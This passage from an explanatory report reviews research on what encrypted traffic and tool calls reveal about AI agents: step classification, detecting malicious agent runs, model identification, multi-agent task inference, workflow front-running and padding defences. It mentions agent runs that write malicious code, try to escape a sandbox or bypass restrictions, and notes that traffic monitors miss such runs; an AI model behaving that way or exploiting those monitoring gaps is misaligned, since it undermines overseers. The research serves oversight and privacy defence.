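The second test tried eight methods on 2,101 segments, each belonging to one of the 47 groups. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score about 2%, but always answering "search" would score 25%.

The methods succeeded mostly on common steps. The ten largest groups contained 72% of the segments but accounted for 91% to 96% of each method's correct answers. This means the best method recognised about 60% of the segments in those ten groups and at most 15% of those in the other 37. Two of the ten, "task prompt" and "conversation input", appear to describe instructions reaching the agent rather than the agent's own decisions.

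The test has too few examples to judge some of the rare steps an auditor would care about most. It contains five exploit attempts and two attempts to bypass a restriction, but 50 segments of SQL injection, a way of attacking a database through a website's input fields.

Related steps were often mistaken for each other. In one set of results, 37 of 204 page fetches were misclassified as searches, and 35 of 527 searches were misclassified as page fetches. Because the categories overlap, a test with broader ones might produce higher scores.

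Li and colleagues used the agent's log to mark where each step began, so the classifiers only had to label segments that were already separated. An observer with only the traffic would also have to find the boundaries, and errors there would lead to errors in the labels.

An observer who "reads a plan" from this traffic therefore recovers an incomplete list of step types. An average run has 13 steps, so at 46% accuracy the observer would label about six correctly, without knowing which six. If the errors were independent, the chance of labeling every step correctly would be about 1% even in a six-step run.

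In the box buyer's case, such an outline might suggest that the agent searched, opened a few pages and wrote an answer. It would not include the prices, the search terms or the reason for choosing a supplier. A real internet provider could add the addresses of the suppliers' websites to the outline, which the ANT tests hid from the classifiers.

### Harmless or malicious

In the third test, the methods had to pick out the malicious runs. All 13 had an accuracy above 90%, but calling every run harmless would give 90.4%. The counts below follow from the published rates for the 189 harmless and 20 malicious runs.

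| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "harmless" | 90.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 of 20 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 of 20 | 2 |

AWF caught three malicious runs and wrongly flagged three harmless ones, so it had the same accuracy as a detector that flags nothing. Seven of the 13 methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. The most accurate method, Tik-Tok, made four errors in total, so it caught at least 16 of the 20 malicious runs.

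Security research has long had this problem. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) reports that several papers proposed methods that were less accurate than always choosing the larger class. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing recall and false-alarm rates alongside accuracy.

Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods, including NetMamba, found nearly all the attacks on a test website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. An attack on a website involves scanning and repeated probing, which create unusual traffic. Writing malicious code creates much the same traffic as writing any other code, because the difference is in the text, which encryption hides.

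Tik-Tok and three other methods did fairly well on all three types. Li and colleagues suggest that the misuse runs differed from normal coding in their repeated attempts to get around restrictions, calls to the model and changes of strategy. But the methods may partly have learned to recognise three particular tasks. A security team testing its own website could produce the same traffic as an attacker. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents, similarly argues that tools that record only a program's actions on a computer cannot distinguish a benign task from a malicious one, because they don't record the agent's intent.

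Malicious runs would also be much rarer in an ordinary company than in the test set, where they made up almost 10%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are malicious. At the rates in the table, Deep Fingerprinting would catch 85 of them and raise about 1,060 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy, the failure to account for such imbalances, as a common pitfall.

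### Should employers audit agents this way?

Li and colleagues want to let network administrators and security teams check what agents do without reading private content. They cite a Microsoft survey in which 58% of organisations were concerned about unapproved use of generative AI. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to spy on people, but argue that building defences requires studying the leak.

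In *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026) also propose auditing agents through their traffic, without knowing how the agents work internally. Their system counts the delivered and failed messages between each pair of agents, so that a message outside the normal chain of command stands out. They demonstrated it only in a simulation of agents exploring a grid and did not measure how well it detects misbehaviour.

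*Detecting Shadow AI*, the November 2026 paper on unauthorised agents, is more sceptical. It objects to the cost and uncertainty of traffic analysis, and argues that inferring topics comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that an oversight tool should leave alone. The results from ANT support the concern about uncertainty. The upkeep could also be considerable, because each update to Claude Code could change the traffic. ANT's recordings come from version 2.1.212, and Anthropic's documentation already describes features that require version 2.1.239.

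The intrusion is harder to judge. The employer doesn't read the content, and a list of steps reveals less than a conversation's text or topic, but an employer who records the steps of every task still learns a lot about how someone works.

*Detecting Shadow AI* also argues that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent. An agent that keeps a connection to a model open and runs commands behaves the same way as a normal automation script that does this with an ordinary web service, so a detector that looks only at behaviour must treat the two alike. The paper concedes that real agents may differ from real scripts in finer details, such as the rhythm of streamed replies. ANT cannot show whether they do, because all its recordings come from agents. It tests whether a classifier can tell one agent task from another, but an employer would first have to find the agents among the other traffic on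 the network.

The paper's alternative is a program on each employee's Windows computer. Once an hour, it checks which programs are connected to known AI services, whether those programs also run commands, and which agents are installed. It reads no prompts or files, and it shows the employee a notice instead of blocking the agent. In a small test on one computer, with administrator rights, it found 11 of 12 simulated agents and flagged none of the nine harmless programs.

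With this approach, an agent that worked intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three, and the program cannot detect agents that run entirely in the cloud, which the paper leaves to network and cloud controls. The monitoring also intrudes on employees, because the hourly reports form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. The paper notes that French employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand and, in companies with at least 50 employees, consult the works council. An employer who audited network traffic for the same purpose would presumably face similar duties.

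Employers can get the same information more reliably from logs for agents they have approved. Anthropic's desktop app can send an organisation a record of every search the model runs, which includes the search terms only if an administrator turns that option on. An employer could therefore see an accurate list of searches without their content, whereas the best classifier in ANT identified fewer than half of all steps.

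## Teams of agents: inferring the shared task

When a team of agents shares a job, each agent sends its own requests to a model, and the combined traffic can reveal what kind of work the team is doing. In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues picked the correct kind of task from ten possibilities about 85% of the time. Their classifier still did much better than chance without size information, so padding alone would not fully hide the task.

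### Two ways to arrange a team

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced MARBLE, software that runs teams of agents in several arrangements. Pouryousef and colleagues used two of them, the star and the graph. In a star, a central planner gives each agent part of the work and combines the results. In a graph, every agent can write directly to every other agent.

Suppose the box buyer's request goes to a planner and three specialists, which cover prices, delivery times and contract terms. In a star, the planner sends out three assignments and merges three answers. In a graph, each of the four agents can write to the other three, so a full round has 4 × 3 = 12 messages, or 20 with five agents.

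Claude Code offers something close to both arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, subagents report to a main agent, while the members of an "agent team" write to each other directly. Agent teams are experimental and off by default. Their members exchange messages through files on the user's computer, so someone on the user's network would see the agents' calls to the model but not their messages to each other. Pouryousef and colleagues assume an observer with the same view.

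The arrangement of a team affects when its agents call the model and how much they send. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* by running teams of four agents 500 times in each of three arrangements, with the same model and kind of task. The table covers the stage in which the agents discuss the problem.

| Arrangement | Requests to the model per run | Requests within 50 milliseconds of the previous one | Tokens per request, with reply | Duration |
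|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after another | 14 | 0% | 1,800 | 81 s |
| Star | 16 | 55% | 2,700 | 105 s |
| Every agent to every other | 30 | 38% | 1,100 | 32 s |

In Lamagna and colleagues' version of the star, one agent proposes a solution and the others review it at the same time, so several requests leave almost together. When agents take turns, each waits for the one before it, so no two requests coincide. Lamagna and colleagues caution that the exact values apply only to their setup of one model on one computer.

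The arrangement of a team of agents can itself be worth keeping secret. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) warns that a team's arrangement can reveal which agents matter most and help competitors copy the design. That paper covers leaks through a team's answers, not through its traffic.

### Ten kinds of work

The benchmark's ten categories are bargaining, research, coding, database problems, bug fixing, resolving software issues, writing long reports, clinical reasoning, contract analysis and debate. Each has 15 tasks, and teams of two to five agents attempted each task up to 15 times in both arrangements. All agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models could not reveal the task.

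The paper reports 2,838 of these runs in its abstract but 3,970 in its methods section. The researchers reached the larger count by excluding 100 runs without usable recordings from the 4,070 completed runs. That count is better documented, but the paper doesn't explain why the two differ.

The observer sees only the packets between the agents and the model, not any messages between agents. Such messages would create their own traffic if the agents ran on different machines. The table shows balanced accuracy over the ten categories.

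| What the classifier could use | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, all measurements | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| All agents, without size information | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| One agent, all measurements | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Up to four agents, all measurements | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% |

The abstract reports accuracy of "up to 90.7%", but the detailed results don't include that figure. The 85.3% and 86.0% figures are safer to rely on because the paper describes the tests that produced them.

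In each round of testing, the researchers put all attempts at a task in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier had to recognise, for example, contract tasks it had never seen. This is a harder test than the one for the ANT dataset, where the same assignment may have appeared in both training and testing. But with 15 tasks per category and five rounds, each round tested the classifier on only about three new tasks per category.

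The categories also differ in ways that have little to do with teamwork. Four come from MultiAgentBench, and each of the other six comes from a separate collection, such as medical exam questions or reports of software faults. Each collection has its own format and typical length, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the source of the question. Seven of the ten most informative measurements for graphs, and five of the ten for stars, covered only the traffic that agents sent to the model. For each arrangement, only one covered the model's replies alone.

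Pouryousef and colleagues treated the length of the request as a shortcut in their single-user tests and repeated those tests without it, but they report no such check for teams. The results without size information are less vulnerable to this shortcut, so they are better evidence that the work itself leaves a pattern in the traffic.

### Why padding alone cannot hide a workflow

Withholding size information from the classifier imitates perfect padding, which would make all packets look the same size. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31 percentage points for graphs and 27 for stars. Padding could therefore help a lot, but the classifier was still right more than five times as often as guessing would be.

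Padding does not hide the order and timing of the agents' work. An agent that queries a database has to wait for the result before it calls the model again, whereas agents in a debate can answer each other almost immediately. Tasks also differ in how many rounds they need and how long the replies are, and padding does not change this. It also leaves the number of packets visible, so an observer can still tell that a reply is long when it arrives one token at a time.

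The padding that providers have added may protect less than the test suggests. OpenAI's obfuscation field, for example, pads the model's streamed replies, but much of the size information that identified tasks was in the agents' requests, which the harness would have to pad itself. Hiding the pauses as well would require something like sending data at a constant rate, which adds traffic or delay.

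Pouryousef and colleagues did not pad any real traffic, so 54.0% and 58.7% are estimates of what an observer could still learn after padding. Padding that only partly hides sizes would leave more information, but the remaining timing signal would probably be weaker on a busy network than on the single server where they recorded the traffic.

### One agent, or an unfamiliar arrangement

If the agents run on different networks, an observer may see only one of them. One agent's traffic was enough to identify the task 66.5% of the time in teams arranged as a graph and 78.0% in teams arranged as a star. The researchers do not explain the difference. The teams had only two to five agents, and a single agent might reveal much less in a team of 50.

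An unfamiliar arrangement of agents lowered the classifier's accuracy more. Accuracy averaged 83.0% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52.0% when it was trained on graphs and tested on stars, or the reverse. Lamagna and colleagues found that the same kind of task produces different numbers of requests and different pauses when the agents coordinate differently, which may explain the drop.

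A company could therefore make its traffic harder to interpret by changing the arrangement of its agents from time to time, though this might also affect the quality of their work. Zhu and colleagues found that stars and graphs scored about equally well on research tasks, while a tree, with several layers of planners, scored worst and used many tokens. An observer with recordings of both arrangements might also lose much less accuracy than one with recordings of only the wrong arrangement, but Pouryousef and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on both.

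All these tests were closed-world. Real agents would also do work outside the ten categories, and the classifier would have to assign that work to one of them. The recordings had already been cut into separate runs, which would be hard to do if a team worked on several jobs at once.

Rare tasks would be difficult to pick out even without these complications. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 team runs involve contract analysis. If the classifier is right 86% of the time for every category and spreads its errors evenly across the other categories, it will label about nine of the ten correctly. It will also label about 15 other runs as contract analysis, so most of the runs it puts in that category will not belong there.

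The choice of model is another reason for caution. Llama 3.2 3B is smaller than any model Zhu and colleagues tested. A completed run did not necessarily solve its task, since a run could also end by reaching the limit on rounds. A stronger model might need fewer rounds or use its tools differently. Real teams may also combine several models, and the benchmark cannot show whether this would make their tasks easier or harder to recognise.

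### Which model is answering?

The other half of the benchmark covers single users who send prompts to one of ten open models. An observer who knows which model is answering can choose a classifier trained on that model, which Whisper Leak might require. *LLMmap* (2024) identifies models from their answers to chosen questions. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify them from encrypted traffic alone.

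The researchers succeeded 95.7% of the time on prompts that the classifier had not seen, compared with 10% for guessing. The abstract gives 97.7%, which *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats, but the detailed results give 95.7% for all measurements. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with 20.

Bursts, the runs of consecutive packets in one direction, were the most informative. The table shows how well the classifier did with each group of measurements alone and with all the measurements except that group.

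| Group of measurements | Used alone | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Burst measurements combine the amount of data in a burst with its duration and the pause before the next one, so they reflect both how the server splits a reply and how fast the model generates it. Leaving out packet sizes or timing did not make the inference worse, because the burst measurements contained much of the same information.

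Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a defence that hides only sizes or only timing would leave the main leak open. The table doesn't quite establish this, because the test removed packet sizes but kept the number of bytes in each burst, which real padding would also change.

The researchers also estimated the leak without relying on a classifier's accuracy. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. By their estimate, the amount of data in a reply's bursts provides 3.02 of those bits, and the time between packets provides 1.68. The two overlap, so they can't be added.

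The classifier recognised two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, 100% and 96.7% of the time, so the signal does not come only from a model's architecture. One of the two had received further training in scientific reasoning, which can change how a model writes its answers. The software around the models may also contribute to the signal. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any given model, and Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this burst may come from a fixed record that the server adds to the stream. A record containing the model's name, for instance, would have a constant length. A provider could standardise such records without changing the text of any reply.

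### What the internet does to the signal

Pouryousef and colleagues captured the traffic as close to its source as possible, and for teams they recorded it on the server's internal network interface, so it never crossed the internet. In *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues measured how much distance matters. They ran 16 small models on their own computer, where the average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 to 9.9 milliseconds across models. Within any one model, the time between tokens typically varied by about a millisecond or less.

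When a client in Sweden used the same models on a server in Qatar, the average gap between packets rose to 57–176 milliseconds. The typical variation rose to 100–306 milliseconds, far more than the original differences between models. Simply comparing average speeds no longer worked, but a trained classifier could still identify most of the models.

Alhazbi and colleagues then tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through their websites. They measured success by weighted F1, which gives more weight to the models that appear more often in the data:

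- On a different day, the score was 85%.
- When they trained the classifier in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, it was 74%.
- When the traffic went through a VPN, it was 71%.

Model identification can therefore work on commercial services and real networks, but less well than on a laboratory server. These results are from early 2025, before several providers added padding. No comparable test exists for inferring the tasks of agent teams. Long network paths should distort size patterns less than timing, because delay does not change the size of a message, though network equipment can split or merge packets.

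### Recognising the kind of prompt

The six prompt categories were summaries, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The mean accuracy of 76.7% comes from the abstract, but the highest score in the detailed results is 67.4%. The lower figure is better supported and is still about four times the accuracy of guessing.

Requests alone gave 51.7% accuracy, mostly because of their length. A typical request for a summary was 1,388 bytes long, presumably because it included the text to summarise, while typical requests in the other categories were between 78 and 283 bytes. The researchers therefore used only the replies for their main test, which produced the 67.4%. Adding the requests lowered the score slightly, to 65.1%.

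Summaries were the easiest category to recognise, with an F1 score of 78%, and code was the hardest, at 55%. The classifier misclassified 16% of code prompts as mathematics and 15% of mathematics prompts as code. Both kinds of prompt tend to produce answers in several structured steps at a similar pace. The test used new prompts, but only ten per category, so a wider range of questions could give quite different results.

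### Rewording prompts and varying the temperature

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested two defences that require no change to the network. The first rewords the user's prompt or adds text around it while keeping its meaning. Adding instructions before and after the prompt, a technique borrowed from *LLMmap*, reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The second defence changes the model's temperature. Accuracy fell to 75.0% at temperature 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. Because accuracy did not fall steadily as the temperature rose, a provider could not simply raise the temperature until the leak became acceptable. McDonald and Bar Or found almost no effect from temperature in Whisper Leak, but they were trying to detect a conversation's topic rather than its model.

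In both tests, the classifier was trained on replies from one fixed configuration. The lower scores therefore apply to an observer who doesn't adapt when a service changes its behaviour. An observer who also recorded replies to reworded prompts and at several temperatures might regain some of the lost accuracy. The defences also have drawbacks for users, because extra instructions can change an answer and a higher temperature makes it less predictable.

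The researchers tested both defences only on model identification for single users. Neither directly changes how a team divides its work or how long its tools take, so the defences may do little to hide a team's task.

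## Messages between agents and tool servers

The benchmark for teams covered only the traffic between agents and their model. Agents that belong to different companies also send messages to one another and to outside tools, over networks that neither side controls. They can call tools through MCP and hand tasks to one another through A2A, the open Agent2Agent protocol.

Messages between agents and tool servers can leak information in two ways. Someone on the network can record the pattern of the encrypted traffic without reading it. The operator of a tool server, or anyone who obtains stored messages, can read the text. Padding and similar defences work only against the network observer, because the others can already read the messages.

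### Who calls whom

*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) examines what the communication graph reveals. This graph records which agent contacts which, when, how often and with how much data. Encryption does not hide it, since the addresses stay visible.

In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a public description of its skills, address and login method. An observer who matches an address to its card may learn that a company has just contacted a contract-review agent. In Dangol's example, a search for a sanctions-screening agent, followed by calls to payment and contract-review agents, suggests that someone is putting together a cross-border deal. The operator of a registry, where agents look for other agents by skill, gets this information directly from the searches, while a network observer usually has to infer it from addresses and repeated patterns.

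A few companies could already record much of the graph. Dangol looked up 1,424 addresses from the public registry of MCP servers and found that Cloudflare fronts 42% of them. Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together front 75%. This doesn't mean that any of them analyses the traffic, and each handles only the connections to its own customers' servers. A company that decrypts traffic for a customer could also read the messages, and padding would not prevent this.

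### Recognising a workflow from its pattern

Dangol measured the leak by recording A2A traffic from the protocol's official sample agents, which ran on OpenAI and Gemini models. The agents completed 270 workflows of nine types, with three combinations of agents for each type. A classifier received only the endpoints' identifiers and the time, length and direction of each message. It identified the correct type 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

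The classifier was right 37% of the time after the first three-tenths of the workflow and 67% of the time after four-tenths, which matched its accuracy on the whole workflow.

Streaming contributed almost nothing to this result. When Dangol merged each streamed response into a single message, the average workflow shrank from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. The classifier relied on the order of the agents and the amount of data each returned. Grouping tokens, which helps protect a chatbot's replies, would therefore do little here.

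However, the classifier could not reliably recognise workflows it had not seen before. When Dangol left one combination of agents out of the training data and tested the classifier on that combination, accuracy fell to 18%, and the classifier never recognised seven of the nine types. An observer who has recorded the box buyer's company placing many orders could probably recognise the next one. If the company replaced its budget-checking agent with two new ones, the observer might have to record a new set of orders. Dangol therefore describes the threat as recognition of recurring workflows, and says that an observer cannot tell the purpose of a new one from the graph alone.

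A smaller check suggests that MCP traffic has the same weakness. Dangol sent 200 workflows of five types to a single MCP server, so the classifier could not use server addresses to tell them apart. It still identified the type of 99% of the workflows, compared with 20% for guessing. Dangol warns that the workload was synthetic, because each type used a fixed sequence of tools and the tools returned responses of clearly different sizes. MCP's ordinary web connection therefore exposes a usable pattern, but the 99% is not an estimate for real tool traffic.

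Dangol ran the same analysis on microservices, the small programs that call one another inside a large website, and identified their workflows 92% of the time, compared with 66% for agents. But inside a company's own systems, the operator is best placed to record the calls and already has the data. Calls between different companies' agents can be observed by outsiders who have no other access to the work.

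### From reading a workflow to interfering with it

Dangol argues that this leak threatens a workflow's integrity as well as its privacy. He uses integrity to mean that a workflow can run as its owner intended, without an outsider using advance knowledge to steer or pre-empt it. Agents often act without waiting for a person to review each step, so an observer who recognises the start of a workflow may have time to act before it ends. A rival who recognised the start of the box buyer's usual order could try to buy a supplier's last pallets first. Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges already do something similar, called front-running, when they see a pending transaction and place their own ahead of it.

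An observer with limited resources has to choose which workflows to interfere with. Dangol measures how well the traffic guides that choice with a capture ratio, which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. If the observer can act on exactly as many workflows as there are of the wanted type, it is:

capture ratio = (precision − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

Precision is the share of the observer's chosen workflows that are of the wanted type, and the base rate is that type's share of all workflows. In the A2A recordings, each type accounts for 30 of the 270 workflows, so an observer who chose 30 at random would find about three of the wanted type. After the first fifth of each workflow, the capture ratio was 0.41, which corresponds to about 14 of the 30. With complete recordings it was 0.63, or about 20, but an observer who waited for the complete recording would be too late to interfere.

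Dangol also tested in real time whether an observer could use a workflow's opening messages to predict what it would do and act first. The test had 100 rounds for each of three scenarios.

| What the observer tried to do | Success with ordinary encryption | Success with uniform sizes and timing | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a scarce slot from a high-value workflow | 100% | 53% | 50% |
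| Interfere with the choice of the next agent | 100% | 26% | 25% |
| Bid first for the item the workflow wanted | 100% | 18% | 17% |

The perfect scores are largely due to the design of the test. Dangol built both the agents and the resource they competed for, and the opening messages differed according to what the workflow would do next. The experiment shows that an observer can win such a race when the pattern is clear, but nobody has shown this against a company's working agents.

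The advantage also depends on how well a workflow's type predicts its value. If one cardboard order is worth a hundred times more than another but produces the same traffic, the observer can't tell which to target.

### What it costs to hide the pattern

Dangol first tested two defences on the A2A recordings. One gave agents fresh identifiers for each interaction, so that an observer could not link it to earlier ones. The other made all messages the same size and sent them on a fixed schedule. Fresh identifiers alone left accuracy at six times chance. Uniform sizes and timing alone reduced it to 4.2 times chance, or about 47%. The two defences together reduced it to chance.

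The paper attributes the failure of fresh identifiers to the endpoints carrying little information in this collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding fresh identifiers to the other defence removed all the remaining leakage. The identifiers probably carried much of the same information as sizes and timing, so an observer could still learn much of it when only one of the two was hidden.

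A second set of tests used six workflow types over a live A2A connection, so guessing the type would be right 17% of the time. In these tests, the defences had a measurable drawback.

| Defence | Type recognised | Data sent | Time per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1× | 1× |
| Sizes rounded up to fixed steps | 99% | 1.5× | not reported |
| Bursts of dummy messages | 98% | 1.2× | not reported |
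| Tor and fresh identifiers | 65% | not reported | 22× |
| Nym and fresh identifiers | 73% | not reported | 32× |
| Uniform sizes and timing, fresh identifiers | 36–37% | about 5× | 6× |
| Constant-rate sending | 23% | 16× | not reported |
| Constant-rate sending, fresh identifiers | 17% | 16× | not reported |

The Nym network mixes messages from many users to hide who is talking to whom. For the rows on Tor and Nym, Dangol used a simpler classifier than the one in the other rows, which had been trained on the protected traffic. Even against this simpler classifier, both networks gave little protection relative to the delay they added. They hide a message's route, but an observer next to the agent can still record the number and size of messages.

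Only constant-rate sending also hides the number of messages, which grows with the length of a workflow. A company that can't send 16 times the data may still get most of the protection against interference. On the live connection, uniform sizes and timing with fresh identifiers left recognition at 37.5% but cut the capture ratio to 0.02. The observer could still name many workflows correctly but no longer pick out a chosen type with any confidence.

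Oblivious HTTP, an existing internet standard, separates a request's sender, which a relay can identify, from its contents, which a gateway can read. The classifier still recognised 65% of workflows sent this way. Making message sizes uniform lowered this to 52%. Also keeping the number of messages constant and using fresh identifiers lowered it to 30%, but multiplied the data sent by about 13 and the delay by about 11. Dangol attributes the remaining recognition to tiny timing differences on the one computer that ran the whole test.

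Other companies would have to cooperate too. In a simulation where half of the agents on the receiving end adopted uniform sizes and fresh identifiers, accuracy was still 91%, and when three-quarters did, it was 79%. Fresh identifiers also conflict with A2A, which lets a server send updates to a client's fixed address and usually ties login to a lasting identity. Dangol proposes that clients fetch their own updates and log in with tokens that prove what an agent may do without revealing which agent it is, but leaves that form of login for later work.

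### What the operator of a tool server can read

*Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) describes an agent that asks for the weather at its user's doctor's office. The weather service receives the clinic's coordinates, even if the agent runs at home. In the paper's preliminary tests of a prototype smart-home agent, most tool calls contained personal or sensitive details in the request alone.

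Tool descriptions, arguments and results can be enough to reconstruct what a user asked for. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models this information from simulated dialogues and asked them to infer the user's request. Other models judged whether each guess matched the original request. The guesses matched 73% to 86% of the time, depending on which model made them. The paper's headline figure of over 85% is for the best of the six models. Yao and colleagues assume that one server handles every call for a request. A server that handles only one of the calls would give its operator much less information.

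Inferring lasting facts about a person is harder. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyTrace, a benchmark for this kind of inference. It has 1,000 synthetic people, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship, religion and name, in a mix matched to population statistics. Each person used an agent for four tasks, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 calls to real MCP tools on 25 servers.

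A language model then tried to guess all 17 attributes from the tool calls, without seeing the conversation. It was right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when it had only the list of attributes. That is an average of about 4.5 correct attributes per person instead of about three.

The model was much less accurate on identifiers than on other attributes. Four of the 17 attributes were identifiers: name, phone number, email address and government number. The model got only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right, nearly all of them names. On the other 13 attributes, it was right about 34% of the time, based on the published totals, compared with at most 24% for guessing. It inferred citizenship correctly in 58% of cases and religion in 50%, though some nationalities and religions are common enough to guess correctly fairly often.

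Duan and colleagues then varied what the model could read.

| Information available | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 17.97% |
| Tool information and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, with results | 24.54% |
| The same, with arguments | 27.71% |
| Everything from one task | 26.25% |
| Everything from four tasks by the same person | 32.77% |

Arguments, the details that an agent sends to a tool, were the best evidence. Adding the tool's results lowered the score slightly, possibly because results often include options unrelated to the user, such as hotels the agent did not choose.

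The names and order of the tools hindered inference about the user. This doesn't conflict with Dangol's findings, because the targets differ. A sequence of calls can show that someone is booking a trip without showing who they are or what they believe. Duan and colleagues also left out message sizes and times, so their result doesn't establish what a network observer could infer. They call tool calls a side channel, but the useful information came from the arguments and results, which are message content.

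Linking sessions raised the score more than any other change to a complete record. A gateway that handles all of a company's tool calls can easily link sessions if each user has a fixed account. The operator of a single server has less to link. With only one server's calls from one task, the model was right 24.24% of the time. In a matched comparison, access to the whole task added about three percentage points.

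Profiling at this level is cheap but unreliable. The main model analysed all 4,000 tasks for $46, or about a cent each. Three other models scored between 25% and 28%. When Duan and colleagues let the main model pick the attributes it found evidence for in the calls, it picked about three per person and was wrong on more than half of them. An advertiser might still find such guesses useful, but an insurer who relied on them would treat many people wrongly.

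The results could be too high or too low for real users. One language model wrote each task and another played the user. Both had the full profile, so the tasks may contain clues that a real person would not give. But real people use agents for far more than four tasks, which could reveal more about them. Duan and colleagues suggest making queries vaguer, exposing less of each call and keeping sessions separate, but did not test any of these.

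### Verbose messages and the structure of a team

Messages between agents can also reveal how a team works, because an agent that receives another's answer tends to build on it. If the box buyer's contract specialist writes that a 12-day delivery would breach a deadline, it probably got the 12 days from the delivery specialist. Someone who can read all the agents' messages can use such connections to map which agents pass work to which others. Agents that pass on their full reasoning presumably leave many more of these clues than agents that send only "12 days".

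Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, measured how well the text reveals which agents are linked. On average, a linked pair ranked above an unlinked pair 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two later papers try to disguise the links without reducing the team's performance.

*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* describes a defence that keeps two versions of the team's messages. The agents work with the real version, while outsiders see one rewritten to hide some real connections and add signs of false ones. In one set of tests, this lowered the score to between 0.64 and 0.68, while simpler defences, such as instructions to the agents, left it between 0.70 and 0.81. The team's accuracy on its tasks changed little, although decoys that differed more from the real structure reduced it more.

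This works only if outsiders never obtain the original messages. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusion* that the originals can leak, for example from an agent's memory. Their defence makes the originals themselves misleading by having agents send extra messages to other agents they would not normally contact. It tests candidate messages beforehand and keeps those that hardly change the recipient's answer.

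With the fake messages, the F1 score for recovering links fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When the attacker tried to filter out suspicious messages, the filters removed so many genuine ones that the score fell further, to about 0.5.

Cheung and colleagues tested how adding fake links affected accuracy in 18 combinations of model, team structure and question set. In 16 of them, they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. In the other two, both star-shaped teams answering graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by about two points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than five. Three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens. Three more used another 1,000 but added less protection than the first three.

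Neither defence is designed for a network observer. Phantom structure injection leaves the real messages on their real routes, so their timing and addresses still reveal the team's structure. Cheung and colleagues' defence does send fake messages between agents, which might confuse such an observer, but they tested it only against attacks that read the text. Each fake message also draws on the sender's real work, so someone who reads the traffic could find private details in more places.

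### Sending less

Agents often send each other more data than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models from 2024 in teams where a coordinator hands work to other agents, with tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. Messages between agents contained unnecessary private data in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final answers. Checking only the final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. In one workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained no unnecessary private data.

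The benchmark counts such a message as a leak even if both agents belong to the same hospital and nobody else reads it. The 68.8% therefore measures needless sharing, which becomes disclosure when the other agent belongs to another company or when someone steals the logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on sensitive information only if the recipient needs it for the task (data minimisation). For example, a scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. A buyer's agent can order cardboard boxes by giving the supplier's agent their size and number, without revealing its spending limit or rival suppliers' quotes.

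Data that an agent never sends cannot leak on this link, even if the encryption fails. Providers return hidden reasoning to clients as encrypted blocks, but research described in Schneier on Security's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that outsiders could read them. A report quoted in the comments says the providers have since fixed the flaw. A provider could avoid the risk on this link by keeping the reasoning on its own servers, but it would have to store and protect it there.

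Omitting a message removes its traffic as well as its text, but a shortened message is still sent, and its new length may reveal something to a network observer.

An agent has to send some details to a tool server to get a useful answer. It can request the weather for a city instead of for a clinic there and get nearly the same forecast, but it can't get directions to the clinic without giving the map service the clinic's location.

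## Research and browsing agents: where the browser runs

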